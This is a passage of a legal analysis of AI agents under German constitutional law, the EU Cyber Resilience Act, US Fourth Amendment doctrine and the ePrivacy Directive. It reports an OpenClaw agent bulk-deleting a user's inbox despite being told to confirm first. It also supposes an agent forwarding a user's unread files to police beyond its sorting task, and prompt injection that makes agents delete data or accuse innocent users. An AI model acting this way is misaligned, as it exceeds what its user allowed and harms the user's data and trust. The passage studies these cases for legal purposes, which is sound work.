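Under section 823 of the Civil Code, someone who violates another person's protected rights must pay for the damage, even if the violation was only negligent. The courts count the general right of personality among these rights. Because the IT-system right is a form of the constitutional right of personality, a judge can use it, through indirect effect, to decide what the civil right of personality covers.

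Wehage found support for this in the wording of the 2008 judgment, which refers to access by "third parties" without requiring them to be officials. Being watched hampers people's freedom whether the watcher is the state or a private party. Wehage nevertheless did not expect major changes to private law, because German courts already let people sue over intrusions into their private sphere.

The right adds protection where data protection law has a gap. Under the statute Wehage examined, a claim required that someone had processed personal data unlawfully. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced most of that statute, but unlawful processing is still the usual basis for a claim. An intruder who has gained control of a laptop but not yet opened a file may have processed no data. The intruder has still breached the system's integrity in the constitutional sense,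 so a civil court could grant protection at that stage.

In contract law, the main question is what the user has agreed to. A company might sell an agent that sorts mail under standard terms that let it read the customer's whole disk. Section 307 of the Civil Code makes standard terms void if they put the customer at an unreasonable disadvantage. In applying this test, Wehage would give great weight to the fact that access to a whole system can expose a person's life. He also argues that if the law requires informed consent for the use of single pieces of data, it must require it all the more for access to the system that holds them. Even an individually negotiated agreement is probably void as contrary to good morals if the customer had to grant access that the service does not need.

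Valid consent does not free the company of all obligations either. Each party to a contract must have regard for the other's rights and interests under section 241 of the Civil Code. Wehage derives from this a duty to avoid accidental deletion, to prevent misuse of the access program by technical means, and to confine access to what the service strictly requires. He was writing in 2013 about software in general, but the result looks much like a legal version of an agent's scope. The mail sorter may read the mailbox and should leave the tax returns alone, even if nobody said so. (When an agent has already destroyed something, product liability may matter too.)

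Scholars disagree about how much protection the state owes beyond this. Wehage thought the state only had to provide remedies against breaches of whatever security the user had set up, and did not have to set standards for secure technology. Heckmann (2011), in a statement for an expert discussion in the Bundestag, described IT security as a joint task of the state, business and society, in which the state has a special responsibility for the internet as infrastructure. The 2021 order goes further than Wehage in one respect, because it can require an authority to have a flaw repaired before anyone has broken in.

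### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union now sets standards for secure technology. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers an agent that a company sells as a program, but generally not free software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the timetable as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements for products apply from 11 December 2027.

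Two of those requirements could matter a great deal for agents. If the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant, a product must protect data, programs and settings against any modification "not authorised by the user", and must process only the data its intended purpose requires. A supervisory authority might apply the first requirement to an agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone. A manufacturer would reply that the Act is about cybersecurity, and that a poor decision by a legitimate program is a quality problem. The text gives some support to both readings.

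Wischmeyer and Friedl deny that the Act fulfils the duty the court laid down in 2021. This is plausible for zero-day vulnerabilities held by the police, because the reporting obligations fall on manufacturers, who cannot report a flaw they do not know about.

### An agent that nobody asked for

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized update to the command-line version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. For about eight hours, everyone who installed the update also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a program more than once. When the site reported the incident, it was unclear who was responsible or what they wanted.

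Accounts of the danger differ. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that thousands of systems had a rogue copy of OpenClaw with full access. It also quoted the security firm grith.ai, which called OpenClaw an agent that the developer had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. An agent that never runs cannot read or delete anything, so Plate's point matters for the harm, but the developer still had not consented to the installation.

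If one of the downloads went to a developer's own laptop in Germany, this was an attack by a third party in the sense of the 2021 order. The developer had agreed to run Cline, but not to anything from the person behind the update. That person used the laptop's functions by making it carry out a command. Even if a single command is not yet access to the system's stored contents, a person who can make a machine install one program could have made it install a worse one, and the court's concept of integrity is aimed at this kind of opening.

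The installation probably also counts as data alteration under section 303a, because adding a program normally changes existing records on the machine. Intent would be easy to show if investigators found the person responsible. Data espionage is less likely, because nothing in the reports indicates that anyone accessed the developers' protected files. In a civil claim against Cline's makers, a developer would have to show that the makers were careless in securing their publishing process. The IT-system right could raise the standard of care, since a firm whose updates run automatically on other people's computers can change the software on all of them. Compensation would be small, however, if the only loss was the time it took to remove OpenClaw.

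None of this shows that the German state breached a specific duty. The damage could have been serious, and a user who installs an update from the usual source has little chance of noticing the problem, but there is no report that a German authority knew of the weakness beforehand. Only the general mandate then applies, and the criminal offences and civil claims partly fulfil it.

### An agent that the user chose

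Later that February, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, described how her own copy of OpenClaw had begun deleting messages from her inbox in bulk. According to Krebs on Security, she had told the agent to confirm before acting. She tried unsuccessfully to stop it from her phone, then had to run to the computer it was on.

The deletion does not seem to have been an attack by a third party. The attacks, infiltration and blackmail mentioned in the 2021 order all involve someone who wants to get into a system. Yue had installed OpenClaw herself and given it access to her mail, and nobody else chose the deletion or gained anything from it.

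One can answer that the state's duties of protection have never depended on malice. The Federal Constitutional Court took its standard of review in the 2021 order from its climate change decision of the same year, and greenhouse gas emitters are not attacking anyone. The court's reasons for protecting computers also apply to accidents, since people depend on their systems and can lose their mail through accidental deletion as well as through an attack.

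This answer only partly works. The climate case concerned life, health and property, which a flood can damage without anyone intending it. The IT-system right protects control over access, and a user who chooses an agent has exercised that control, so a mistaken deletion does not fit the 2021 duty well. Other rights may cover the loss, such as the guarantee of property, which Wischmeyer and Friedl consider relevant when ransomware locks up a system. The user's practical remedy is in contract and tort, where negligence can be enough for liability.

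The result changes if a stranger without the user's permission hijacks the agent through a prompt injection. If a planted email had made the agent delete Yue's inbox, she would have seen the same thing on her screen, but the deletion would have been an attack by a third party and, given intent, an offence under section 303a. It may be hard to tell the two cases apart afterwards without a record of what the agent had read.

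A third possibility is that the agent's maker gives itself more access than the user knows about. The maker is then a third party in the ordinary sense, and much depends on whether the user's consent was valid. Wehage predicted in 2013 that disputes between private parties over the right would shift towards this question of consent.

### Does the duty require rules for agents?

The case for special rules can follow the court's reasoning. An agent with a user's full permissions can do as much damage as an intruder. Users cannot check every command, and Yue's experience suggests that even a specialist may be unable to stop an agent in time. Cybersecurity and data protection agencies have described the risks publicly, so states cannot claim to be unaware of them. The criminal offences do not cover accidents and help little when the attacker remains unknown. The main requirements of the Cyber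 Resilience Act do not apply until December 2027. On this view, parliament should at least require agents to ask before they delete anything irreversibly, to keep a log, and to have a stop command that works.

Opponents can point out that the 2021 duty arose from an imbalance of knowledge. The authority knew of a flaw, while the maker and the users did not. With agents, the makers usually know more about the weaknesses than any authority does, and many of the weaknesses are public. Users also have ways to protect themselves. They can run an agent in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the system outside which it cannot read or write, or they can decide not to install one. (This is less convincing when an agent comes built into a phone.)

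Parliament's discretion is a further obstacle. Parliament may prefer general liability rules to detailed instructions for one kind of software, and may wait to see how the Cyber Resilience Act works. For matters the Act covers, member states cannot block products that comply with it, so Parliament may not be free to add its own product rules. Where EU law fully determines a subject, the court no longer reviews German legislation against the Basic Law's fundamental rights in the usual way.

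A constitutional complaint demanding a law on AI agents would therefore almost certainly fail today. Parliament has taken precautions, and it would be hard to call them completely inadequate before the main part of the EU regime has begun to apply. The argument is stronger as a reason for parliament to act, and for civil courts to read consent narrowly and hold the makers of agents to a high standard of care.

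The 2021 duty would apply directly to agents in one situation. Suppose the police in Baden-Württemberg learn of a hidden instruction that makes a popular agent hand over its user's files. The maker does not know about it, and the police want to keep it for source surveillance. This situation has all three features of the 2021 case, so the police would have to weigh the value of the flaw against the danger to everyone else who uses the agent. Reporting it might help less than usual, because makers cannot yet rule out prompt injection altogether. But the maker could still block that instruction or restrict what the agent can send, so the police would have a reason to report it.

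## US constitutional protection of phones and cloud data

The US Constitution contains no right to the integrity of computers. When the state gets into someone's device or account, Americans rely on the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. American constitutional law also has no close counterpart to the duty of protection in the 2021 German order. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the guarantee of due process does not generally oblige the state to protect people from one another. Americans depend on ordinary law, such as the federal anti-hacking statute, for protection against private intruders.

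The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) sets out two tests for a search. Officers conduct a search if they obtain information by physically intruding on something the Amendment protects, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. The second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had bugged a telephone booth. A search must be reasonable, which ordinarily requires a warrant. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant specifically describes what officers may search.

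### Phones, email and location records

In 2009, San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, found two handguns under the hood of the car and arrested him. They searched his smartphone without a warrant, relying on an old rule that lets officers search whatever an arrested person is carrying. A detective found photographs and videos on the phone that helped connect Riley to a gang shooting.

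In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend to phone data the rule that police may search an arrested person without a warrant. The rule exists to keep officers safe and to stop suspects from destroying evidence. Data cannot injure an officer, and police can prevent remote wiping by putting the phone in a bag that blocks radio signals. A phone also contains far more about its owner than a wallet does. Because a phone may display files stored on a distant server, the Court compared searching those files to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and using it to search the suspect's house. Officers still do not need a warrant in an emergency.

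Riley was carrying his phone, but records held by a company were harder to protect because of the third-party doctrine. Under that doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed it in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about cheques and deposit slips at a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the numbers a telephone customer dialled. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave almost everything in the cloud unprotected.

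A federal appeals court rejected that result for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators looking into fraud at Steven Warshak's Ohio herbal supplement company got about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, using a subpoena and a court order that required less than probable cause. The court held that the investigators needed a warrant. People reasonably expect letters and phone calls to stay private even though a postal worker could open a letter and a telephone company could listen to a call, and the court saw no reason to treat email differently. It distinguished *Miller* because the bank in that case had received the customer's information for use in its own business, whereas Warshak's provider was only an intermediary. The court added a reservation that matters for AI agents, which is that a customer might have no reasonable expectation of privacy if the provider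 announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor the mail.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned the logs that carriers keep of a phone's connections to nearby cell sites, which customers never see. While investigating a string of robberies, the police obtained Timothy Carpenter's logs, again without a warrant. The logs contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that acquiring seven days or more of these records is a search. The majority declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records reveal far more than bank slips do, and because people do not really "share" their location when they can hardly live without a phone and the phone produces the records automatically.

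### The Chatrie decision

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case on location data held by Google, on 29 June 2026. Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search.

In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a certain time. Google first produced anonymous data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Officers chose nine of them and received two hours of their location data, including locations outside the 150-metre radius. They then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

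The data came from Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to be protected and that Chatrie had voluntarily switched the service on. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum quantity of data. Google had also repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on without explaining how often it would record their location. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires a similar opt-in, and people do not give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

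The majority also observed that users consult and edit their Location History like a journal. It therefore resembles emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. According to a commentary on the privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy, this distinction might greatly affect the future of the third-party doctrine.

Justice Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. He reasoned that the data were Chatrie's "effects" because he could edit and delete them and exclude others from them. Storing them with Google did not give them away, just as handing car keys to a valet does not give away the car. Justice Alito, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Barrett, asked why location records should have protection that bank records lack, and whether a Google search history or an Amazon purchase history would now be protected, but the majority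 did not answer this.

The Supreme Court also left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because courts generally admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant. Carpenter and Warshak both lost on similar grounds.

### Searches and seizures instead of integrity

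Under the German test, courts ask whether an outsider has gained access to a system that somebody uses as their own. American courts ask whether what the officers did was a search or a seizure. The two approaches often lead to the same result, but they differ when someone enters a machine without yet learning or taking anything.

In the earlier example, investigators install spyware on Monday and first use it on Friday. Under German law, the interference occurs on Monday, but it is uncertain whether US courts would find a search that early. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that transferring a can containing an unmonitored tracking beeper to a suspect was neither a search nor a seizure. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it held that police conducted a search when they intruded on a suspect's property by attaching a tracker to his car to obtain information. Spyware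 is closer to the tracker in *Jones*, but a court might still date the search from when the spyware begins to collect data.

Manipulation fits better under "seizure". The usual definition comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), which describes a seizure of property as "some meaningful interference with an individual's possessory interests". In that case, employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal drug agents. An agent destroyed a trace of the powder by testing it for cocaine. The court treated this as a seizure because the owners had lost the trace permanently, but found it reasonable because the amount was so small.

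Deleting a file seems to meet this definition easily. If a police officer erases the only copy of a manuscript, its author has lost it as completely as the owners of the powder lost theirs. Changing a password or encrypting a disk to shut someone out of their own files deprives them of possession in much the same way. Whether altering a file qualifies depends on how much the change interferes with the owner's use. Rewriting a settings file so that a program no longer starts interferes with that use, while changing the date a file was last opened probably does not do so meaningfully. A backup would weaken the claim because the owner can recover the file, though even a temporary loss of possession can be a seizure.

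All this depends on data being property. Gorsuch cited support for that view in *Chatrie*, including a Virginia statute that lists computer data as property and can punish unauthorised alteration as "computer trespass". The federal government has also acted as if it needed a judge's approval to delete data. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained a warrant and then removed hackers' malicious scripts from hundreds of privately owned mail servers, without asking the owners first.

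It is less clear whether copying data counts as a seizure. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an officer who wrote down the serial numbers of a stereo had not seized anything. In a 2023 decision that Gorsuch cites, the Supreme Court of Colorado nevertheless held that the police had meaningfully interfered with a man's possession of his search history by copying it.

Accidents create another gap in protection. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a seizure requires an intentional taking of control. An officer who tells an AI agent to erase a folder seizes the folder. If the agent erases it by mistake while looking for something else, the state may not have seized anything, even though the data have lost their integrity in the engineering sense.

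### Police demand an agent's logs and screenshots

Suppose the police suspect a bookkeeper of embezzlement and order an AI company to hand over a month of records from the agent the bookkeeper uses at home. Because the model runs on the company's servers, the records contain the bookkeeper's requests, every command the agent issued, the text of each file it opened, and screenshots that may show a bank page next to a message from a doctor.

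The police are state actors, and the company acts as their instrument when it searches its records on their orders. It is harder to say whether the bookkeeper lost protection by letting the company have the material. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in even ordinary chatbot histories, and *Chatrie* was not about chatbots.

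The government's best argument is that the company is more than a carrier. Warshak's provider delivered his mail to other people, but the bookkeeper addressed requests to the company's own model, which had to process them to answer. The company therefore looks more like the bank in *Miller*. *Chatrie* weakens this argument considerably, because Google was also the only recipient of the location data and used them for its own business, including advertising. An agent's log also reveals at least as much as a record of movements, and if the bookkeeper can reread and delete it, it resembles the journal the majority described. A court that follows *Chatrie* should therefore require a warrant, at least for requests, file contents and screenshots.

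The reasoning in *Chatrie* depends partly on how indispensable phones are. Few people need an agent in the same way, although the majority refused to decide protection app by app. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's report on a 2026 panel about police demands for AI chats, records the panelists' view that existing precedent protects such chats. But they warned that a court might decide otherwise where a user relies on layered agents or third-party plug-ins, because so many firms may have access to the data. If the bookkeeper's agent books a flight, for example, the model company, a calendar plug-in, the airline and a payment firm may each hold part of the record. The police could ask the payment firm for its part, which *Miller* probably still leaves unprotected. The reservation in *Warshak* could also apply if a service's terms allow staff to inspect conversations.

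The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may fill some of the gap. It limits what communications and cloud providers may disclose, and often requires a warrant for the content of messages. The panelists thought the Act covers many chatbots, but conceded that a court could disagree because its definitions are dated. The Act does not require courts to exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating it.

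The police can also start with a prompt and look for the person who wrote it. In September 2025, federal child exploitation investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user from this prompt and the chatbot's reply. A similar warrant could seek the identity of everyone whose AI agent had opened a certain web page or deleted a file with a certain name.

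Courts have not settled how far such reverse searches may go. In Chatrie's case, Google had to scan the location data of 592 million people, according to *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a *California Law Review* article that favours a property-based approach to these warrants. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court has not taken a position.

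Developers can avoid part of the problem by storing less data themselves. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. If an agent kept its log only on the user's laptop, the police would have to get hold of the laptop and, under the reasoning in *Riley*, would need a warrant to search it.

### An agent reports its user

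Under the private-search doctrine, the Fourth Amendment usually doesn't apply when a private party searches on its own initiative and reports what it finds to the government. Officers may then look at what that party has already seen. In *Jacobsen*, drug agents could reopen a parcel because the delivery company's employees had opened it first.

AI companies already make such reports. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a woman using Claude threatened an armed attack on the sheriff's office. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her in September 2026. If nobody in government prompted this, Anthropic acted as a private party, and officers who read only what its staff had read did not conduct a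 search under the Fourth Amendment.

In this case people reviewed the messages before the report went out. An agent with access to email could send a report without human review. If a user asked it to sort 300 invoices, it might open twelve, find signs of fraud and send the whole folder to the police with a summary.

A federal appeals court dealt with a similar excess in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch. AOL's filter had matched the digital fingerprint of an email attachment to that of a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email and all four of its attachments to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened everything. The court treated the center as a governmental entity or, alternatively, as the government's agent. It held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's private search, because AOL had not opened the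 email or looked at the other three attachments. By the same reasoning, police who open the 288 unread invoices conduct their own search.

The twelve files that the agent did read are a harder case. No person had seen them, and appeals courts disagree about whether a fingerprint match alone allows officers to open the matching image without a warrant. The argument for requiring a warrant is stronger with an agent, because a match makes it almost certain what the file is, whereas a model can misread an invoice. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the agent accuse an innocent user. If the agent's summary is detailed and reliable enough, a prudent officer would use it as grounds for a warrant and leave the folder closed until a judge issues one.

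Giving an agent access weakens the user's protection if the agent later makes a report, because the more it has read by then, the more the police may be able to look at without a warrant. The Supreme Court has also long held that people who confide in an informant take the risk of betrayal. *Chatrie* limits what the state may compel a company to hand over, but it does not turn a voluntary report into a search.

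The Stored Communications Act allows the providers it covers to voluntarily disclose the content of messages only under certain exceptions, such as an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues do not decide whether the Act applies to chatbot companies. They examined 27 public documents from six major US companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that trigger a report.

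A private search becomes a government search if officials instigate it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways conducted under federal rules. This included tests that the rules allowed but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. Federal law requires online providers to report child abuse material they know about, but not to look for it. If Congress required AI companies to have their agents watch users for signs of crime, the companies would be much closer to the railways in *Skinner*. No court has yet decided how much government encouragement would turn an AI agent's search into a government search.

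### A government agency runs an agent on a suspect's device

If the FBI sends its own AI agent into a suspect's laptop, the state is plainly acting. It also obtains information by intruding on the suspect's property, so this is a search under either test. The FBI needs a warrant unless the suspect consents or there is an emergency. This holds even if the AI agent sends what it finds to a private model company, since the suspect never gave that company anything.

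The agency could instead try to use an agent the suspect already has, by ordering its maker to redirect it. The maker would then be acting as the government's instrument. It should make little difference that the suspect had given the agent access to the whole disk, because the suspect did so to get work done, just as Google's users switched on Location History to use their phones. It is less clear whether a court can force a company to turn its product against a customer. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but it withdrew the case before an appeals court could rule.

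American law allows such searches for less serious crimes than German law does. A German court may approve a remote search for evidence only in cases of particularly serious crime. In the United States, probable cause to believe that a laptop contains evidence of an ordinary fraud can be enough.

The warrant must still define the search, which is difficult when software decides where to look next. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, objected in *Chatrie* that the warrant let officers choose which users to investigate further but gave them no criteria. A warrant that told an agent to "find evidence of fraud" would have the same weakness, except that a model would make the choices. A judge could limit the folders, dates and tools, and require the agent to get approval before searching further. No appellate decision yet requires such limits for agents.

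An agency might argue that an agent does not conduct a search if it shows officers only evidence of crime. In *Jacobsen*, the court held that the chemical test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. AEI's *Chatrie v. United States and You* criticises this logic and warns that investigators could escape the Fourth Amendment by assigning "queries" to a private company. The argument is weak for an agent on a laptop, because the agent has to enter the machine and read innocent letters to find an incriminating one, whereas the chemical test could not read anything. The argument might be stronger where the data are already on a company's servers.

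Legal scholarship offers only partial guidance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, a symposium essay, argues that courts should consider the risk of pervasive, unregulated surveillance by AI agents, but it applies this argument to networks of cameras and other sensors. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) notes that the Trump administration's March 2026 legislative recommendations on AI never mention the Fourth Amendment.

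The agent may also damage the machine it is searching. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Ramirez* (1998) that excessive or unnecessary destruction of property during a search can violate the Fourth Amendment even if the entry was lawful. This could help a suspect whose files an agent wiped by mistake, because the suspect would not have to show a seizure. But the suspect would have to prove afterwards what the agent did and why it was unreasonable. The Fourth Amendment has no general counterpart to the German rules on logging and undoing changes in source surveillance, so an American suspect may have such protections only if the judge wrote them into the warrant.

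## Agents built into phones and computers, and the EU rule on device access

A company that makes an operating system or a browser can add an agent through an update, even if the computer's owner didn't choose to have one. The update reaches machines that people already own and can hardly do without. The constitutional rights described so far do not bind such a company directly. In the European Union, however, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires anyone, including private firms, to get consent before storing or reading information on somebody's device, with narrow exceptions.

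### Signal's case against built-in agents

The best-known critics of built-in agents work for Signal, a messaging service whose end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt a message. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari presented their criticism in *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025), a talk at the CCC's annual hacker congress in Germany.

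Operating systems used to manage the machine's resources and give applications a stable base, and they were largely neutral about what the applications contained. An agent built into the operating system works across all applications, watching and anticipating what the user does, and the company that develops it has final control.

An agent also needs extensive access. In an interview that Digital Watch transcribed in *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), Whittaker gave the example of an agent that books a restaurant and tells the user's friends. It needs the calendar to find a free evening, the browser to find the restaurant, a credit card to book it, and the contacts and messages to reach the friends. Each permission is reasonable for the task, but together they give the agent access to most of the user's digital life. Whittaker compared this to root access, the permission to do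 anything on a machine, though she conceded that she was using the term loosely and that not every agent technically has it.

The agent then brings together data that used to sit in separate applications. This data may end up in a database or in the context window, the text the model is currently working on, and an attacker who breaks into either gets all of it at once.

A phone has to decrypt a message to show it, so encryption does not protect the message from an agent that can see the screen or open the message store. *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Whittaker's remark at Davos in January 2026 that "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker only has to hijack the context window. An attacker might be able to do that with a prompt injection on the restaurant's web page, without breaking into the phone.

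The steps are sound, but the conclusion goes a little too far. Encryption still stops the network operator and Signal from reading messages, and it never protected them from someone who controls the sender's or recipient's phone. A built-in agent matters because it could put software that reads messages on millions of phones by default. The danger also depends on the design, since modern phones keep apps apart and an ordinary agent app cannot open Signal's messages unless the maker of the operating system provides a way in. The argument is therefore strongest against Apple, Google and Microsoft, and against any agent on a desktop computer, where a program running under the user's account can often read most of the user's files. When asked whether she objected to agents as such, Whittaker said her concern was mainly how companies were building them.

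### Recall

Whittaker and Tiwari's main example is Recall, which Microsoft announced for Windows in May 2024. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and saves it in a database on the computer. Software extracts the text so that the user can later search for a recipe or an invoice seen weeks before. Recall shows what happens when an operating system reads everything on the screen, though it is not an agent in the full sense because it takes no action on what it records.

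Microsoft originally planned to turn Recall on by default. Security researchers objected, and Whittaker told 404 Media that it was a "plaintext honeypot", an unencrypted store that would attract thieves. Microsoft withdrew Recall and reworked it. According to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*, users now have to turn it on themselves and use Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. Recall can also filter out passwords and private browsing windows, according to ITdaily's *Signal Closes Windows Recall’s Eyes*. Microsoft released Recall in the spring of 2025, about a month before Signal moved to block it, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations*.

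Microsoft defends Recall by pointing to these changes and to where the data are stored. The company says Recall encrypts the screenshots, analyses them on the computer and never sends them to Microsoft. On this view, Recall is a private record that the owner can choose whether to keep.

In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), a May post on Signal's blog, jlund objected that Recall still captured messages and that Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to prevent this. Only users could exclude Signal from Recall, and they had to do it by hand. Signal therefore uses a digital rights management tool made for film studios. Windows lets an application mark its window as protected, and any screenshot of that window comes out blank. Signal now sets this mark by default on Windows 11.

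The workaround may stop screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired sight from working properly, so Signal lets users turn it off after a warning. Microsoft could presumably have avoided the problem by excluding messaging apps by default, as it already does with private browsing windows.

The post also disputes that data are safe just because they are processed locally. A model that never sends a document anywhere could still scan the whole disk and build a profile for targeting advertisements in other programs. The objection is fair, although there is no sign that Recall does this.

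Whittaker and Tiwari want developers to be able to mark an application as sensitive, which would keep agents out unless the user lets them in. They also ask for permissions that users can grant or refuse for each application, plain information about what data an agent reads and what happens to that data, and legal protection for researchers who probe such systems. They say public criticism by technical experts forced Microsoft to rebuild Recall.

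Some makers have started to separate the agent from the user's own applications. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser inside the company's desktop program that receives nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. Previously, an agent in Cowork had to use the user's own browser, which was already logged in to other services. A separate browser is enough for looking up a restaurant's opening hours, but to book a table and tell the user's friends, the agent would still need a payment card and a way to send messages.

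### People who wrote to the user

Microsoft's defence is weaker for people other than the computer's owner. Suppose Anna, who has never switched Recall on, sends a photograph of a medical letter to Ben, who has. Ben's computer may screenshot the letter, extract the text and add it to a searchable index. Piracy Monitor's *Signal blocks Microsoft’s Windows Recall auto-screenshot feature to improve privacy, unlicensed captures* (2025) quotes a similar example, in which one careful person's passwords, photographs and encrypted messages end up in databases on everyone else's machines. Signal's protection helps Anna only if it is active on Ben's computer, and she cannot switch it on for him or see whether he has switched it off.

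A similar problem arises in WhatsApp. According to Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity*, Meta's built-in assistant can summarise a conversation at one participant's request without the other's consent, and the summary passes through Meta's servers. A setting called advanced chat privacy prevents this, but users have to turn it on for each chat.

Recall copies Anna's letter without anyone deciding to copy that particular letter, and keeps it in a form that an intruder can search for the word "diagnosis". Access Now accepts that private correspondence has always carried the risk that the recipient will share it, but Ben would have had to decide to photograph his screen or show the letter to a friend.

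The law gives Anna little help. The GDPR applies to information about her wherever it is, but exempts what Ben does for purely personal purposes. A company that receives the data cannot rely on Ben's exemption, which matters for the WhatsApp assistant but much less for a program that really keeps everything on Ben's computer. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people do not know that somebody is using their information, and warns that they then cannot exercise their rights. The German IT-system right would not help Anna either, because the system is Ben's.

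### What Article 5(3) requires

Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, in its present form since 2009, covers storing information on a user's "terminal equipment" and gaining access to information already stored there. Either is lawful only if the user has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information, especially about the purpose.

The rule has two exceptions. One allows storage or access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication. The other, more important for agents, allows storage or access that is strictly necessary for a provider to deliver an online service the user explicitly requested. For example, an online shop may store a small file that records what is in the customer's basket, because the basket would not work without it. The shop may not rely on this exception to record which other sites the customer visits.

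Because the rule is in a directive, each member state has to write it into its own law. A user in Germany relies on the German statute, which German courts interpret in light of the directive. Unlike the IT-system right, the statute binds a software company directly.

Recital 24 of the directive gives the reason for the rule. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation but creates no duties. Recital 24 describes users' devices and the information on them as "part of the private sphere", which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, and names spyware and hidden identifiers as tools that can enter a device without the user's knowledge. Much like the German court in 2008, the recital starts from the idea that the device itself should be protected.

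In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 5(3) covers any information, whether or not it is personal data, because the rule protects the user's private sphere from interference. The case involved an online lottery company that showed participants a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked is not consent, because consent takes an active step. Consent must also meet the GDPR's standard, so it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

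The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, interpreted the rule broadly in its Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024. Under the guidelines, the rule covers any device that can connect to a public network, from a laptop to a car, regardless of who put the information there, how much there is, or how long it stays. A company "stores" information even if it only instructs software on the device to generate it. It "gains access" when it takes active steps to obtain information, for example by sending code that makes the device send it back. Either storage or access is enough to trigger the rule, even if one firm sends the instructions and another receives the data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but many of the authorities that enforce the rule helped write them.

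Article 5(3) is much easier to trigger than the German right, because it applies whether or not a device holds enough to reveal a person's character and whether or not the user could expect to control it. But the article covers only storing and reading. If an agent wiped a disk without reading or writing any files, it would destroy the integrity of the data in the security sense, and the article would give the owner little protection. The German right also protects against manipulation.

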